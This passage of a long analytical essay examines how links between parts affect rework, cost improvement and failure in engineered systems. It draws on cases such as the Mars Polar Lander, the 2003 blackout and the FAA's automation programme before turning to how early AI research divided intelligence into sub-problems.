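Suppose that each job a team completes creates a tenth of a job of rework for every other team. With ten teams, each has 90% of a job left after the first pass, 81% after the second, and so on, so each team eventually does the equivalent of ten jobs. With eleven, every pass creates as much work as it completes, so the project never ends, even if all the teams are competent and the individual links are fairly weak.

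The extra work comes from the number of links per team, not the size of the programme. The table assumes that each new team affects all the others. If each team affects only four others and receives rework from only four, at 10% each, the work per team stays at 1.67 jobs whether there are five teams or five hundred.

The same formula shows how much a near-decomposable design can save. Suppose the ten teams that needed ten times their original work are split into two groups of five. Links within each group stay at 10%, but a good interface cuts links between the groups to 1%. Each team now receives 0.45 units of new work for each unit done, and its total falls from 10 times the original work to 1.82 times. Removing the links between the groups would only lower it to 1.67 times. So a programme can benefit greatly from division without being fully decomposable, as long as its designers can make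 the links between groups that weak.

In the example with equal links, six teams spend half their effort on rework. Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, who did fieldwork at a German car manufacturer, report that rework caused by starting from unfinished information can take up as much as half of engineering capacity.

Smith and Eppinger applied their model to the design of brake systems at General Motors. The full matrix had more than 100 design parameters, of which 28 formed a coupled block. They asked engineers how much each of these parameters depended on the others, and turned the answers into rework proportions of 50%, 25% or 5%. In the model, the team would have to settle the car's rate of deceleration about seven times and the required force on the pedal about six times. Some parameters, such as the space for the brake drum, would need hardly any rework.

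The largest group of repeated tasks concerned stopping distance. It caused little delay because the engineers already had a computer simulation that made each repetition fast. The second group concerned heat, for which they had few such tools, so each repetition could require a slow laboratory or road test. In response, General Motors began a substantial effort to build better models of how brakes heat up. Two programmes with the same coupling can therefore take very different amounts of time, depending on how long it takes to test each change.

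The brake study is more an illustration than a test. Its model had no data on how long tasks took, so the totals are calculations from the engineers' estimates. Smith and Eppinger argue that small changes in the numbers did not alter which groups of tasks stood out. This supports their diagnosis of the brakes but not the exact totals.

In their model, a project with too much coupling produces more and more work. Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003) also model the quality of the design, in *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*. Each team makes decisions about its own component, and the performance of the whole depends on how those decisions interact. Even if every component is simple, the result can be what they call a rugged landscape, with many designs that no small change will improve, most of them worse than the best one available. Depending on the conditions, the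 project may also swing back and forth between designs or drift towards a poor one.

The same swinging can happen in a shower when one person controls the hot tap, another controls the cold, and the water takes ten seconds to reach them. When the water feels cold, the first person opens the hot tap while the second closes the cold one, and ten seconds later it is scalding. Then both reverse. Each correction is sensible, but it responds to water that left the taps before the previous correction. The two people could solve the problem by telling each other what they were about to do. Mihm and colleagues include immediate communication and the exchange of preliminary information among their remedies, along with dividing the design into modules.

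Early information has a drawback too, because a team that starts work before the figures are final may have to do it again. Unfinished information caused the rework that Terwiesch and colleagues found at the car manufacturer, but waiting for final figures takes time.

### How links slow improvement

The rework model describes a single project with an end point. Many technologies instead improve over decades, as people make thousands of attempts to produce them more cheaply. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) ask how links between components affect how fast a technology improves in this way.

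Their model technology has *n* components, each with its own cost. A change to any component also changes the costs of some others, and *d* is the number of components affected, including the one that the inventor meant to change. Each attempt at innovation goes as follows:

1. The inventor picks a component at random.
2. The inventor draws new random costs for that component and all the others it affects.
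3. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the inventor keeps the change, and otherwise rejects it.

A dice game shows why links slow this down. A player who has rolled a two with one die has a one in six chance of rolling a lower number next time. If the player has three dice showing twos and must roll them all together, the chance of a lower total is less than one in twenty, because a bad result on one die can cancel a good result on another.

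In the simplest version, the chance that an attempt succeeds is proportional to *c^d*, where *c* is the current cost. A successful attempt lowers the cost by an amount proportional to *c*. The average rate of decline is therefore proportional to *c*^(*d* + 1), and solving that equation gives a cost that falls in proportion to

*t*^(−1/*d*)

after *t* attempts. The full result is *t*^(−1/(*γd*)), where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. The simple version has γ = 1. Ignoring constant factors and a slow start, it gives:

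| Components affected by each change (*d*) | Cost after 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed to cut the cost to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 1/10 | 1,000 |
| 6 | About 1/3 | 1,000,000 |

The total number of components does not appear in the exponent. A technology with more components improves slowly for longer at first, but after that it improves at the same rate as a smaller one with the same *d*. As with the teams, the number of links per part matters much more than the number of parts.

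#### Bottlenecks

In a real design, some components affect many others and some affect none. McNerney and colleagues show that the component whose links make it hardest to improve tends to determine how fast the whole design improves.

A component can become cheaper in two ways. The inventor can pick it directly, or can pick some other component that affects it. In either case, the attempt redraws the costs of a whole group of components, and small groups are the easiest to improve. So the pace at which a component improves depends on the smallest group that contains it. McNerney and colleagues write the size of that group as *d*ᵢ^min for component *i*. The pace of the whole technology depends on the component for which this number is largest:

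*d** = the largest value of *d*ᵢ^min among all the components

They call *d** the design complexity, and it replaces *d* in the formula for cost.

On an electric bicycle, for example, changing the bell affects nothing else, so the bell has a value of 1. Changing the frame also affects the battery, the saddle and the lights, and no change to another part affects the frame, so the frame has a value of 4. After 10,000 attempts, the bell's cost has fallen to roughly a ten-thousandth of its original level and the frame's only to a tenth, so nearly all the remaining cost is in the frame, and making better bells no longer helps. If standard mountings were introduced so that a new frame affected only itself and the battery, the frame's value would drop to 2, and 10,000 attempts would reduce its cost to about a hundredth.

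Bottlenecks also affect how steadily the cost falls. If many components are equally slow to improve, their lucky and unlucky attempts average out and the cost falls smoothly. If one component is much slower than the rest, the cost can stay nearly flat for a long time and then drop suddenly when an attempt on that component succeeds. The cost fell in irregular steps like these in one simulated design, where the slowest component had a value of 4 and the next slowest a value of 2.

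The number of finished parts can rise quickly despite little progress on the bottleneck, which will determine when the project finishes. A long period without progress is also ambiguous, because a technology with one difficult bottleneck can look the same as one that has stopped improving.

#### Comparison with real technologies

McNerney and colleagues fit their type of curve to the cost histories of coal plants, ethanol, photovoltaic cells and transistors. They rescaled the four series to about the same slope to compare their shapes. The comparison supports the claim that costs fall along this kind of curve, but because of the rescaling it can't show that technologies with fewer links improve faster.

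They also note that costs are commonly reported to fall to 80% of their previous level each time cumulative production doubles, so that the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. In the model, this corresponds to a γ*d** of about 3. But the cost history shows only the product, not γ and *d** separately. Components that are easy to improve but linked in threes (γ = 1, *d** = 3) produce the same curve as independent components that are each hard to improve (γ = 3, *d** = 1). Slow progress in a technology therefore doesn't by itself show that its parts were strongly coupled. The claim that AI was late because intelligence doesn't divide has the same problem, since the separate parts may also have been difficult.

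A proper test would take the design structure matrices of many technologies, calculate *d** for each, and check whether the technologies with lower values had improved faster. McNerney and colleagues propose this test but did not carry it out in the paper. Researchers would have to assume that γ is constant or averages out across technologies, because nobody has a good independent measure of it. Their results would also depend on how finely they divided each design, since a table of whole systems such as "fuel" and "electrical" will give a different *d** from a table of individual parts. And since nobody records every failed attempt, they would need a substitute for the number of attempts, such as the number of items produced.

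The model also leaves out most of what a good engineer does. Its inventor makes random changes and learns nothing from earlier failures, whereas a real one can use physics to rule out most bad ideas. The inventor also cannot change the links, although real improvements often come from redesigning them, as with the bicycle's standard mountings. The model describes how a technology that already works becomes cheaper, so it is of little use for predicting whether a programme will produce anything that works. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) points out that models of this kind explain why repeated attempts tend to improve along a regular curve, but not why the people making those attempts fall into two groups whose results diverge.

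### Knowing the links in advance

In all four models, the links are known before the work begins. Hora knows which parts form a stable unit. The heat model starts with a table of flow rates, and the rework and cost models each start with a completed matrix that doesn't change.

Smith and Eppinger consider the assumption reasonable for a company working in a familiar area, such as General Motors with its brakes, but less so for a completely new or rapidly changing technology. They leave open whether anyone can reliably fill in the matrix for a problem that the organisation knows less well. Even at General Motors, where the technology was mature, they found that the designers generally did not understand the interactions between parameters well.

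Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management*, relax the assumption by modelling a project team that may not fully know what its actions will cause. This model describes a first-of-its-kind programme much better, but under it the team can't simply calculate its total rework at the start.

An approximate picture may not be good enough either. In the example of ten equally linked teams, each team does 3.6 times its original work when rework is 8% per link, 5.3 times at 9%, 10 times at 10%, and 100 times at 11%. At 12% the project never finishes. A planner who believed the links were 9% when they were 11% would underestimate the work by a factor of nearly twenty. The same two-point error matters much less when the links are weak, since going from 1% to 3% raises the total only from 1.1 to 1.37 times the original work.

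Someone defending a divisible programme doesn't need exact figures if good evidence shows that the links between its parts are far below the level at which rework becomes unmanageable.

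## Complicated and complex systems, and how a whole fails when its parts work

Roughly, engineers can know the links between parts in advance in a complicated system but not in a complex one, where a design structure matrix would soon be out of date. People who say that a programme can be divided into parts usually want to class it as complicated. But a complicated system can also fail while every part does what its designers specified, so a programme correctly classed as complicated still carries some risk.

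### Recipes, rockets and children

Glouberman and Zimmerman (2002), in *Complicated and Complex Systems*, use three tasks to distinguish simple, complicated and complex problems. Following a recipe is simple, because a good recipe works every time and needs no particular expertise. Sending a rocket to the Moon is complicated. It takes experts from many fields, but rockets are alike in the ways that matter, so one success makes the next more likely. Raising a child is complex, because raising one gives parents experience but no assurance of success with the next. Glouberman and Zimmerman thought reformers of Canadian health care, the paper's subject, had wrongly treated it as a complicated problem. They didn't think complex problems were hopeless, since people do raise children.

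David Snowden, a management researcher then at IBM, developed a similar scheme around 1999 and called it Cynefin, a Welsh word for habitat. It sorts situations by how easily people can connect causes with effects, and recommends a way of acting in each. In a complicated situation, experts can work out the connection before they act, as a mechanic does with a rattling car. In a complex one, people can see it only afterwards, so they should try several small experiments and expand the ones that work, much as a new café finds out what its neighbours will buy. Snowden also has a category for chaotic situations, in which people must act first to restore some order. Cognitive Edge's *thinking like a farmer*, a post about health care from Snowden's company, warns that treating a complex problem as a complicated one can be catastrophic.

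Amaral and Lee (2006), in *Engineering Complex Systems*, apply the distinction to sending people to Mars. The journey poses hard problems, such as radiation, weightlessness and landing a heavy load, but engineers can work on each one separately and then combine the solutions. A colony that produces its own food and oxygen needs an ecosystem, which they argue exists only as a whole. Their example is Biosphere 2, a sealed dome in which eight people tried to live from 1991 to 1993. Crops did badly and the oxygen supply fell by a quarter, and Amaral and Lee say the reasons are still unknown.

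The oxygen loss did have an explanation, though. The geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and his colleagues had reported in 1994 that microbes in the dome's rich soil were consuming oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. The concrete walls hid the problem by absorbing the carbon dioxide that the microbes gave off. Ordinary analysis could therefore trace the links in a complex system, but only after the experiment had gone wrong, as Snowden would expect.

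Amaral's colleague Julio Ottino, a chemical engineer, classes the Boeing 747 as complicated rather than complex, although it has about three million parts. For Ottino, as for Amaral and Lee, a complex system is one that organises itself without outside direction, as a flock of starlings does. *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, a briefing from the IET, a British engineering institution, attributes complexity to the nature of the interactions rather than the number of parts.

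Sheard, Cook and colleagues (2015) apply the distinction to engineering practice in *A Complexity Primer for Systems Engineers*. They think the usual method of dividing a problem until each part is simple enough to solve works well for a car but badly for a transport network, whose parts act independently and produce emergent behaviour. They advise engineers to "think like a gardener, not a watchmaker" when working on such systems.

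The label can also depend on the task. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) describes a diagram by the organisational theorist Ralph Stacey, which sorts problems by how certain people are about the outcome and how much they agree on what to do. Detailed plans suit problems where certainty and agreement are both high, such as routine gall bladder surgery. A human body is complex by any of these definitions, but a surgical team can remove its gall bladder by following a plan. So showing that a programme deals with a complex system does not show that the programme's tasks are complex.

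### Tests an engineer could run

To use these definitions on a real project, an engineer has to turn them into something measurable.

To find out whether testing the parts predicts the whole, the engineer measures each part alone, writes down how the assembled system should perform, and then assembles it and compares. Weighing every item in a suitcase predicts the weight of the full suitcase very well, but interviewing eight people separately predicts much less well how they will get on in a shared house.

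*Do the links change during operation?* The engineer can test this by making the same small change at different times and checking whether it has the same effects. Squeezing a bicycle's brake lever does much the same thing on Monday as on Friday, but closing one lane of a ring road might add a minute to a journey at eleven in the morning and forty minutes at five in the afternoon.

An engineer can test whether the parts of a system adapt to one another by leaving a change in place and measuring again later. When a town widens a road, traffic may move faster for a few months, until more people decide to drive, whereas a gearbox does not change when it is connected to a better engine.

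*Systems Engineering in an Age of Complexity* (Calvano and John, 2004) uses the management writer Peter Senge's terms "detail complexity" and "dynamic complexity" for roughly the distinction between complicated and complex systems. Most of the risk lies in getting individual parts to work when the complexity is in the detail, and in the system as a whole when it is dynamic, because small causes can then have large effects. A manager could look for evidence of which kind a project has by counting, in its fault reports, how many problems began inside one part and how many began between parts.

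Applied to some familiar systems, the tests might give these answers, which are rough judgements and not measurements:

| System | Do parts predict the whole? | Do links change? | Do parts adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Mostly | Little | No |
| Power grid | Mostly, in normal running | Yes, when a line fails | Somewhat |
| City traffic | Poorly | Yes, hour by hour | Yes |
| Sealed ecosystem | Poorly | Yes | Yes |

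The grid, like many real systems, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Sheard and colleagues accept this and treat complexity as a spectrum.

A more serious objection is that people often decide whether a problem was complicated or complex after they know what happened. The Moon landings succeeded, so they now serve as the standard example of a complicated problem. If the first few crews had died, someone would probably have said that spaceflight is complex and that NASA was foolish to divide the work into parts. A label chosen this way has no value for forecasting. Flyvbjerg's choice of which projects to call modular had the same weakness.

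Complexity is a matter of degree, but tests for it are still useful. It is best to run them early and write down the answers before anyone knows the outcome. If a team predicts that two subsystems will work together without surprises, an outsider can watch the first attempt to join them and count the surprises. But Sheard and colleagues warn that engineers can rarely tell in advance exactly which complexity they can safely ignore. The leaders of a first-of-its-kind programme also have no whole system to test for a long time. They can join a few early parts, which gives good evidence about those parts but weaker evidence about the rest.

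### Reliability arithmetic

When engineers want to know how likely a whole system is to work, they often start with its parts. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, needs all of them, and each works 99.9% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that the whole machine works is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so a machine made of excellent parts fails nearly two times in three. To raise the figure to 99%, its builders would need parts that fail only about once in 100,000 times. If a 747 needed all of its three million parts, and each failed on one flight in a million, everything would work on only about 5% of flights. Aircraft are much safer than that because designers make sure that most single failures don't matter, often by fitting a spare.

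A spare adds less protection if it can fail along with the part it backs up. If a pump and its spare each fail 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, both should fail together only 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). But the two pumps may share a power cable, a manufacturer or a careless mechanic, which makes them more likely to fail together. Engineers call a failure that disables several parts for the same reason a *common-cause failure*.

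Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both. Shared causes then stop both pumps 0.1% of the time. Each pump also fails by itself 0.9% of the time, so both fail separately at the same time 0.0081% of the time (0.009 × 0.009). The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if the pumps failed independently. If the shared cause would also disable a third pump of the same kind, adding that pump only lowers the chance of losing every pump from 0.108% to 0.100%. A different kind of pump on a separate power supply would help much more.

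Accounting for common causes makes the arithmetic more realistic, but it still leaves out failures caused by interactions between working parts. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts. Even if only one pair in 100,000 interacts harmfully, the machine will have about five such pairs, and testing the parts separately won't find any of them. Near-decomposable designs help here as well. If the designers could confine all interactions to a hundred groups of ten parts, only 4,500 pairs could interact.

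### Accidents without broken parts

An office building has a smoke alarm that unlocks the front door so that people can escape a fire. One night a worker burns some toast, which sets off the alarm and unlocks the door. A thief walks in and takes the laptops, even though the toaster, the alarm and the lock have all worked as specified.

The sociologist Charles Perrow called a failure caused by interactions among parts a *system accident*. His examples usually involve several small failures at once, but a system accident can also happen when every part works as specified, as in the office. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that two properties make such accidents likely. The first is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily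 see or understand. Whoever bought the office toaster, for example, wasn't considering burglary. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one event follows another so quickly and with so little slack that nobody can intervene. If the alarm rang in a porter's room two minutes before the door unlocked, the porter could check the toast and cancel the alarm, but in a real fire that delay might kill someone.

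In Calvano and John's summary, Perrow concluded that systems with both properties are inherently vulnerable, and that most attempts to make them safer will fail or make things worse. A safety device, like the automatic lock in the office, is another part with its own links to the rest of the system.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also looks for the causes of accidents in interactions but is more hopeful about preventing them. She treats safety as a problem of control. The parts of a system must stay within certain limits when they act together, and a controller has to enforce those limits. The controller may be a computer, an operator, a manager or a regulator, and it needs the power to act, information about what is happening, and an accurate model of the system. Accidents happen when control is inadequate, for example when an action that is safe at one time is taken at the wrong time.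 In the office, the door should have unlocked only for a fire, but the lock received no information except the alarm signal, so a more reliable alarm would not have kept the thief out.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Its signal stopped as planned before it entered the atmosphere, and nobody heard from it again. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by the Special Review Board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, concludes that the lander was probably lost because its descent engines shut down too early.

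1. About 1,500 metres above the ground, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the movement of unfolding typically produced a false signal that lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
2. The software read each sensor a hundred times a second and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always met this condition.
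3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was wrongly signalling contact. The false signals had ended by then, so every sensor passed.
4. The software could now act on a touchdown, and it still had one on record. It shut down the engines immediately.
5. The lander fell the remaining distance and hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

The individual design choices were sensible. The engines had to stop within a twentieth of a second of a real touchdown, or the lander might tip over. The software started reading the sensors early to keep the computer's workload steady, because sudden changes had caused trouble on other missions. The requirements for the whole lander forbade using the sensor data until the last few metres of descent. But nobody copied that rule into the software requirements, so the programmers may not have seen a need to clear the earlier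 record, and nobody tested for it. For the next lander, engineers corrected the fault by adding one line of code.

Nobody can confirm this account, because the lander sent no data during its descent. But engineers twice tested the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal that would have stopped the engines. The JPL Special Review Board had little doubt about the probable cause but could not rule out others. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists some of these, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the lander's design.

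If the account is right, spare sensors would have made failure more likely, because the software stopped the engines when any one leg signalled a touchdown. If each leg had an independent 50% chance of giving a long enough false signal, a lander with three legs would be lost 87.5% of the time.

The software met its written requirements and would have passed a test against them, although a critic could call it a broken part because it did not do what the mission's engineers intended. The error was in one team's document, which left out information about another team's hardware.

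Leveson's account fits the case well, since shutting down the engines is correct on the ground and fatal at 40 metres. Perrow's fits only in part. Events moved too fast for anyone to intervene, but the lander was a complicated system by all the earlier tests, with fixed links and no parts that adapted. People had also foreseen the danger. The mechanical engineers knew about the false signals, and before the landing a JPL safety team had listed an early shutdown as a possible failure. The team stopped worrying after the contractor described the software and its tests. A defender who shows that a programme is merely complicated has therefore not ruled out this kind of failure. Dividing the work among teams helped cause the lander's failure, because each team had only part of the knowledge needed to see the problem.

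Shortages of money and time made such gaps more likely. The project had about half the budget of the previous Mars lander, many of its staff worked 60-hour weeks, and some key areas had only one specialist. The JPL Special Review Board thought these conditions had caused communication between groups to break down. An outside panel estimated that NASA's failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001) reports that the engineers found and corrected a wiring fault but did not repeat the full test of the legs. According to SpaceNews, Thomas Young, who led the outside panel, told reporters that oversight, testing and independent analysis can prevent such mistakes.

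### The 2003 blackout

The links inside the lander stayed the same from launch to landing, but those in a power grid change whenever a line goes out of service, because the electricity it carried moves to other lines.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some of them for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) shows that conditions earlier that afternoon had been ordinary. Demand around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio, was high but below its record. At 3:05 p.m. the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the one that happened next.

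That failure happened when a high-voltage line owned by FirstEnergy, an Ohio company, touched a tree and went out of service. A second line touched a tree about 26 minutes later, and a third about ten minutes after that. The computers in FirstEnergy's control room had been failing since about a quarter past two, and the operators did not realise that their alarms had stopped working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force identifies FirstEnergy's neglect of the trees along its lines as the common cause of all three outages.

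If the three lines had been independent, and each had a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given afternoon, the chance of losing all three that afternoon would have been one in a billion. But the same company had neglected the trees along all three, and each loss pushed more current through the remaining lines. Extra current heats a line and makes it sag closer to the trees. Grid operators must keep the system able to survive any single loss, and after one they have 30 minutes to prepare for the next. A shared cause can bring the next loss before then, and operators who don't know about the first loss won't start preparing.

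Smaller lines then began to overload. Just before 4:06, another major line in Ohio shut down, although it had no short circuit. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, had responded to heavy current and low voltage as it was set to do. Many other relays and power stations disconnected themselves in the next few minutes. Each disconnection protected a piece of equipment but put more strain on the rest of the grid. By 4:12, the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands, and much of the region had lost power.

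Québec largely escaped. It is connected to its neighbours' grid only through direct-current links, which pass on sudden disturbances less easily than ordinary alternating-current lines do. But loosening the coupling in this way also prevents neighbours from sending immediate help when a power station fails.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable. It blamed FirstEnergy for not understanding its system's weaknesses, not noticing that conditions were getting worse, and not trimming its trees, and the regional coordinators for giving too little help. The trigger was also foreseeable, since lines that sagged into trees had contributed to a large blackout in the western United States in August 1996. Perrow could answer that investigators can nearly always find a preventable mistake afterwards, and that preventing this one would not stop the next.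 I think the evidence partly supports both views. Better management could have prevented the first three losses, but the failure spread as fast as it did because of how the grid was connected.

### Organisations with few accidents

From the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They spent time on American aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a nuclear power plant, and called these *high-reliability organisations* because they did dangerous work with few serious accidents. On a carrier, several people watch the same landing, and even a junior sailor can stop it. Officers praise crew members who report their own mistakes, and in an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The researchers replied to Perrow that people can organise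 themselves well enough to keep accidents rare, even in systems like the ones he describes.

Critics have questioned whether these cases answer him. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American military's handling of nuclear weapons, which appeared to have an excellent safety record. He found a series of close calls, some involving the safety measures themselves, and concluded that luck explained part of the record. Leveson and her colleagues have argued that some of the Berkeley cases are less tightly coupled than they seem. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct an error.

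The Berkeley findings are also hard to transfer to a new programme. A carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times and can learn from each near miss. The engineers of the Mars Polar Lander could have copied some of the crew's habits, such as having several people check the same work, but they had only one landing and so could not learn from repeated ones.

### The FAA's Advanced Automation System

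The lander and the grid both failed in use. Large programmes can also fail earlier, when their builders try to join the parts and put the result into service.

In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, decided to replace its controllers' ageing computers, screens and software with a single new design, the Advanced Automation System. IBM won the main contract in 1988. By 1994 the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to more than $7 billion, and the FAA cancelled much of the programme and cut back the rest. Much of the difficulty was in getting many linked computers to work as one system that almost never stopped. The FAA wanted critical services to be available 99.99999% of the time, which allows about three seconds of interruption a year.

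The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam blames the complexity of the task. Large engineering projects, he argues, still follow the model of the Manhattan Project and the Moon landings, in which planners specify a whole system, divide it up, build the parts and join them. That model suited new machines with a clear purpose, but air traffic control was already running, and the new system had to replace the old one while thousands of people and aircraft depended on it. Any change could endanger lives, so safety concerns could block almost every one. Bar-Yam recommends changing such systems gradually, by trying many small improvements alongside the old equipment and keeping the ones that work.

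Sheard and colleagues use air traffic control to make a similar point. They cite cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as many ways of responding as its surroundings have ways of varying. A thermostat that can only turn the heating on can't cool a house in a heatwave. If engineers simplify a new control system until they can fully understand it, they may remove responses that controllers need.

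Government auditors had a more ordinary explanation, which was that the FAA had planned too ambitiously, underestimated the technical work, kept changing the requirements and supervised its contractor poorly. There were long disputes, for example, over computerised versions of the paper strips that controllers used to track flights. If the auditors were right, a well-managed programme of the same design might have succeeded.

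The FAA never tested that possibility, because it replaced the equipment in stages. New displays came into use around 2000, and new main computers were fully working in 2015, several years late. The staged approach eventually produced a working system, which supports Bar-Yam's view, although the managers also had twenty years to learn from the first attempt.

The two explanations also overlap. Controllers may have been unable to say what they needed until they had tried a prototype. If so, the requirements changed partly because of the complexity Bar-Yam describes, and stricter managers might have met the deadline with a system that controllers couldn't use.

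## What early AI research assumed about dividing intelligence

The claim that AI was late because its researchers wrongly divided intelligence into simple sub-problems can be checked against the proposals, memos and reports they left. They did divide their work, sometimes so that several people could share it. But some of them noticed within about fifteen years that the parts kept interfering with one another, and AI remained late for decades after that.

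### The Dartmouth plan

The Dartmouth workshop began as a request for money. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, wanted ten people to work together for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Then they listed seven aspects of the problem:

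1. writing programs that make full use of a computer
2. getting computers to use language
3. arranging artificial nerve cells so that they form concepts
4. measuring how much calculation a problem needs
5. self-improvement
6. forming abstractions from sensory and other data
7. the part that randomness plays in creativity

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal listed several separate problems, such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. The goal was a significant advance on at least one of them by the end of the summer, which is much less than building a thinking machine.

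When Armstrong and colleagues assessed the plan in 2014, they tried to ignore everything that had happened since 1955. They judged it "well decomposed", and its authors as expert as anyone could be in a field that did not yet exist. But they also call its predictions very wrong, because every task in it proved much harder than the proposers had expected. (In their view nobody had completed any of the tasks by 2014, though AI systems have since come much closer on several.)

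A list of parts from the best people available is therefore poor evidence that a problem divides. A reader at the time could have spotted several weaknesses in this one. Its entries are different kinds of thing, since language is an ability, artificial nerve cells are a method, and a measure of calculation is a tool. Three of the entries also overlap. Under language, the proposers suggest that forming a generalisation means adding a new word with rules for its use. Under nerve cells, they ask how the cells could form concepts, and they give abstraction its own entry. Solving any one of these problems would probably have changed the work needed on the other two. The proposers also did not explain what one team would hand to another, so their list gives the rows of a design structure matrix but not the contents of its cells.

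Armstrong and his co-authors think the proposers were misled by their own informal understanding. They knew what words like "abstraction" meant in ordinary life and could capture a little of that meaning in a formal model, so they assumed they could capture the rest. But a task with a short name can still be large, as "learn Chinese" is compared with "buy stamps".

### Subgoals in the General Problem Solver

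In 1957 Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They wanted to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge about any particular problem. A programmer gave GPS a description of the situation, the goal and the available actions, with a table showing which actions reduce which differences. GPS then repeated three steps:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out a difference.
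2. Find an action in the table that reduces this difference.
3. If the action isn't possible yet, make its requirements a new goal and start again from there.

Someone in Leeds who wants to attend a wedding in Rome can plan the same way. The main difference between their current situation and their goal is distance, which a flight reduces. They must be at the airport to board the flight, so getting to the airport becomes the new goal, and a taxi achieves that.

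The method worked on logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and by 1969 Newell and George Ernst had used it on eleven kinds of task. Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, credit this work with substantial progress in managing subgoals, but not in other basic processes such as description and deduction. A person had to describe each problem to GPS in the right form, and writing that description took much of the intelligence needed to solve the problem.

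Subgoals also interfere with one another. In the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle Gerald Sussman described in the early 1970s, blocks A and B stand on a table and block C sits on top of A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that starts by getting A onto B has to move C to the table first, and then can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it starts by putting B on C, it has to dismantle that pile to reach A. The solution takes only three moves (C to the table, B onto C, A onto B), but no program can find it by finishing one subgoal before starting the other. Later planning programs learned to mix the steps of different subgoals, so the coupling was manageable once programmers knew about it.

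### The summer vision project

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set out a plan for MIT's summer workers to build part of a system that could see. Papert chose the task partly because it divides into sub-problems that people can work on independently. The plan was more modest than the story people sometimes tell, in which a professor expected students to solve vision in one summer. The July target was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the workers would move on to patterned objects such as cigarette packs, and then to tools and cups.

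Papert divided the system into ten parts and assigned at least one person to each. One person would measure colours and textures, another would find regions with a constant surface, and others would trace boundaries, describe curves or identify objects. But Papert warned in the memo that separating objects from their background takes so much analysis of shape and surface that it was "inseparable in practice" from describing the regions, which was planned as the next goal. With a striped mug on a striped tablecloth, for example, finding the mug's edge and working out which stripes belong to the mug depend on each other.

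Four years later, Minsky and Papert described the same difficulty across MIT's vision work. Programs that recognised objects usually passed a picture through a series of stages:

1. Record the brightness at each point.
2. Sharpen the contours.
3. Find edges and other features.
4. Group the features into objects.
5. Name the objects.

Every stage made mistakes, and later stages could not query earlier ones. If each of five stages is right 90% of the time and nothing corrects its errors, the final answer is right only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Missed lines led to small grouping errors, which still caused too much trouble when the last program tried to learn from the result. The working systems of 1970 could handle only very simple objects with few shadows or reflections.

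One of their students, Arnold Griffith, got better results by letting information flow both ways. His first program for finding lines often missed real ones but seldom reported false ones. A second program checked whether the lines formed complete, reasonable shapes, and listed places where a line might be missing. The system then ran a slower, more careful test only at those places. This made the system much more reliable for the same amount of computing.

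Minsky and Papert concluded that programs no longer separated cleanly into parts such as pattern recognition, planning and learning, and they planned to remove the boundaries between their vision programs completely. The new system would still consist of small modules, each able to flag doubtful input or report why it had failed. An executive program would direct them, because nobody yet knew how to let modules communicate freely with one another.

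### SHRDLU and the combinatorial explosion

SHRDLU, one of the most admired AI programs of the early 1970s, was written by the MIT student Terry Winograd to hold typed conversations about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It could answer questions such as "Does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" and explain why it had moved a block. Once told that a "steeple" was a stack of two cubes and a pyramid, it could build one.

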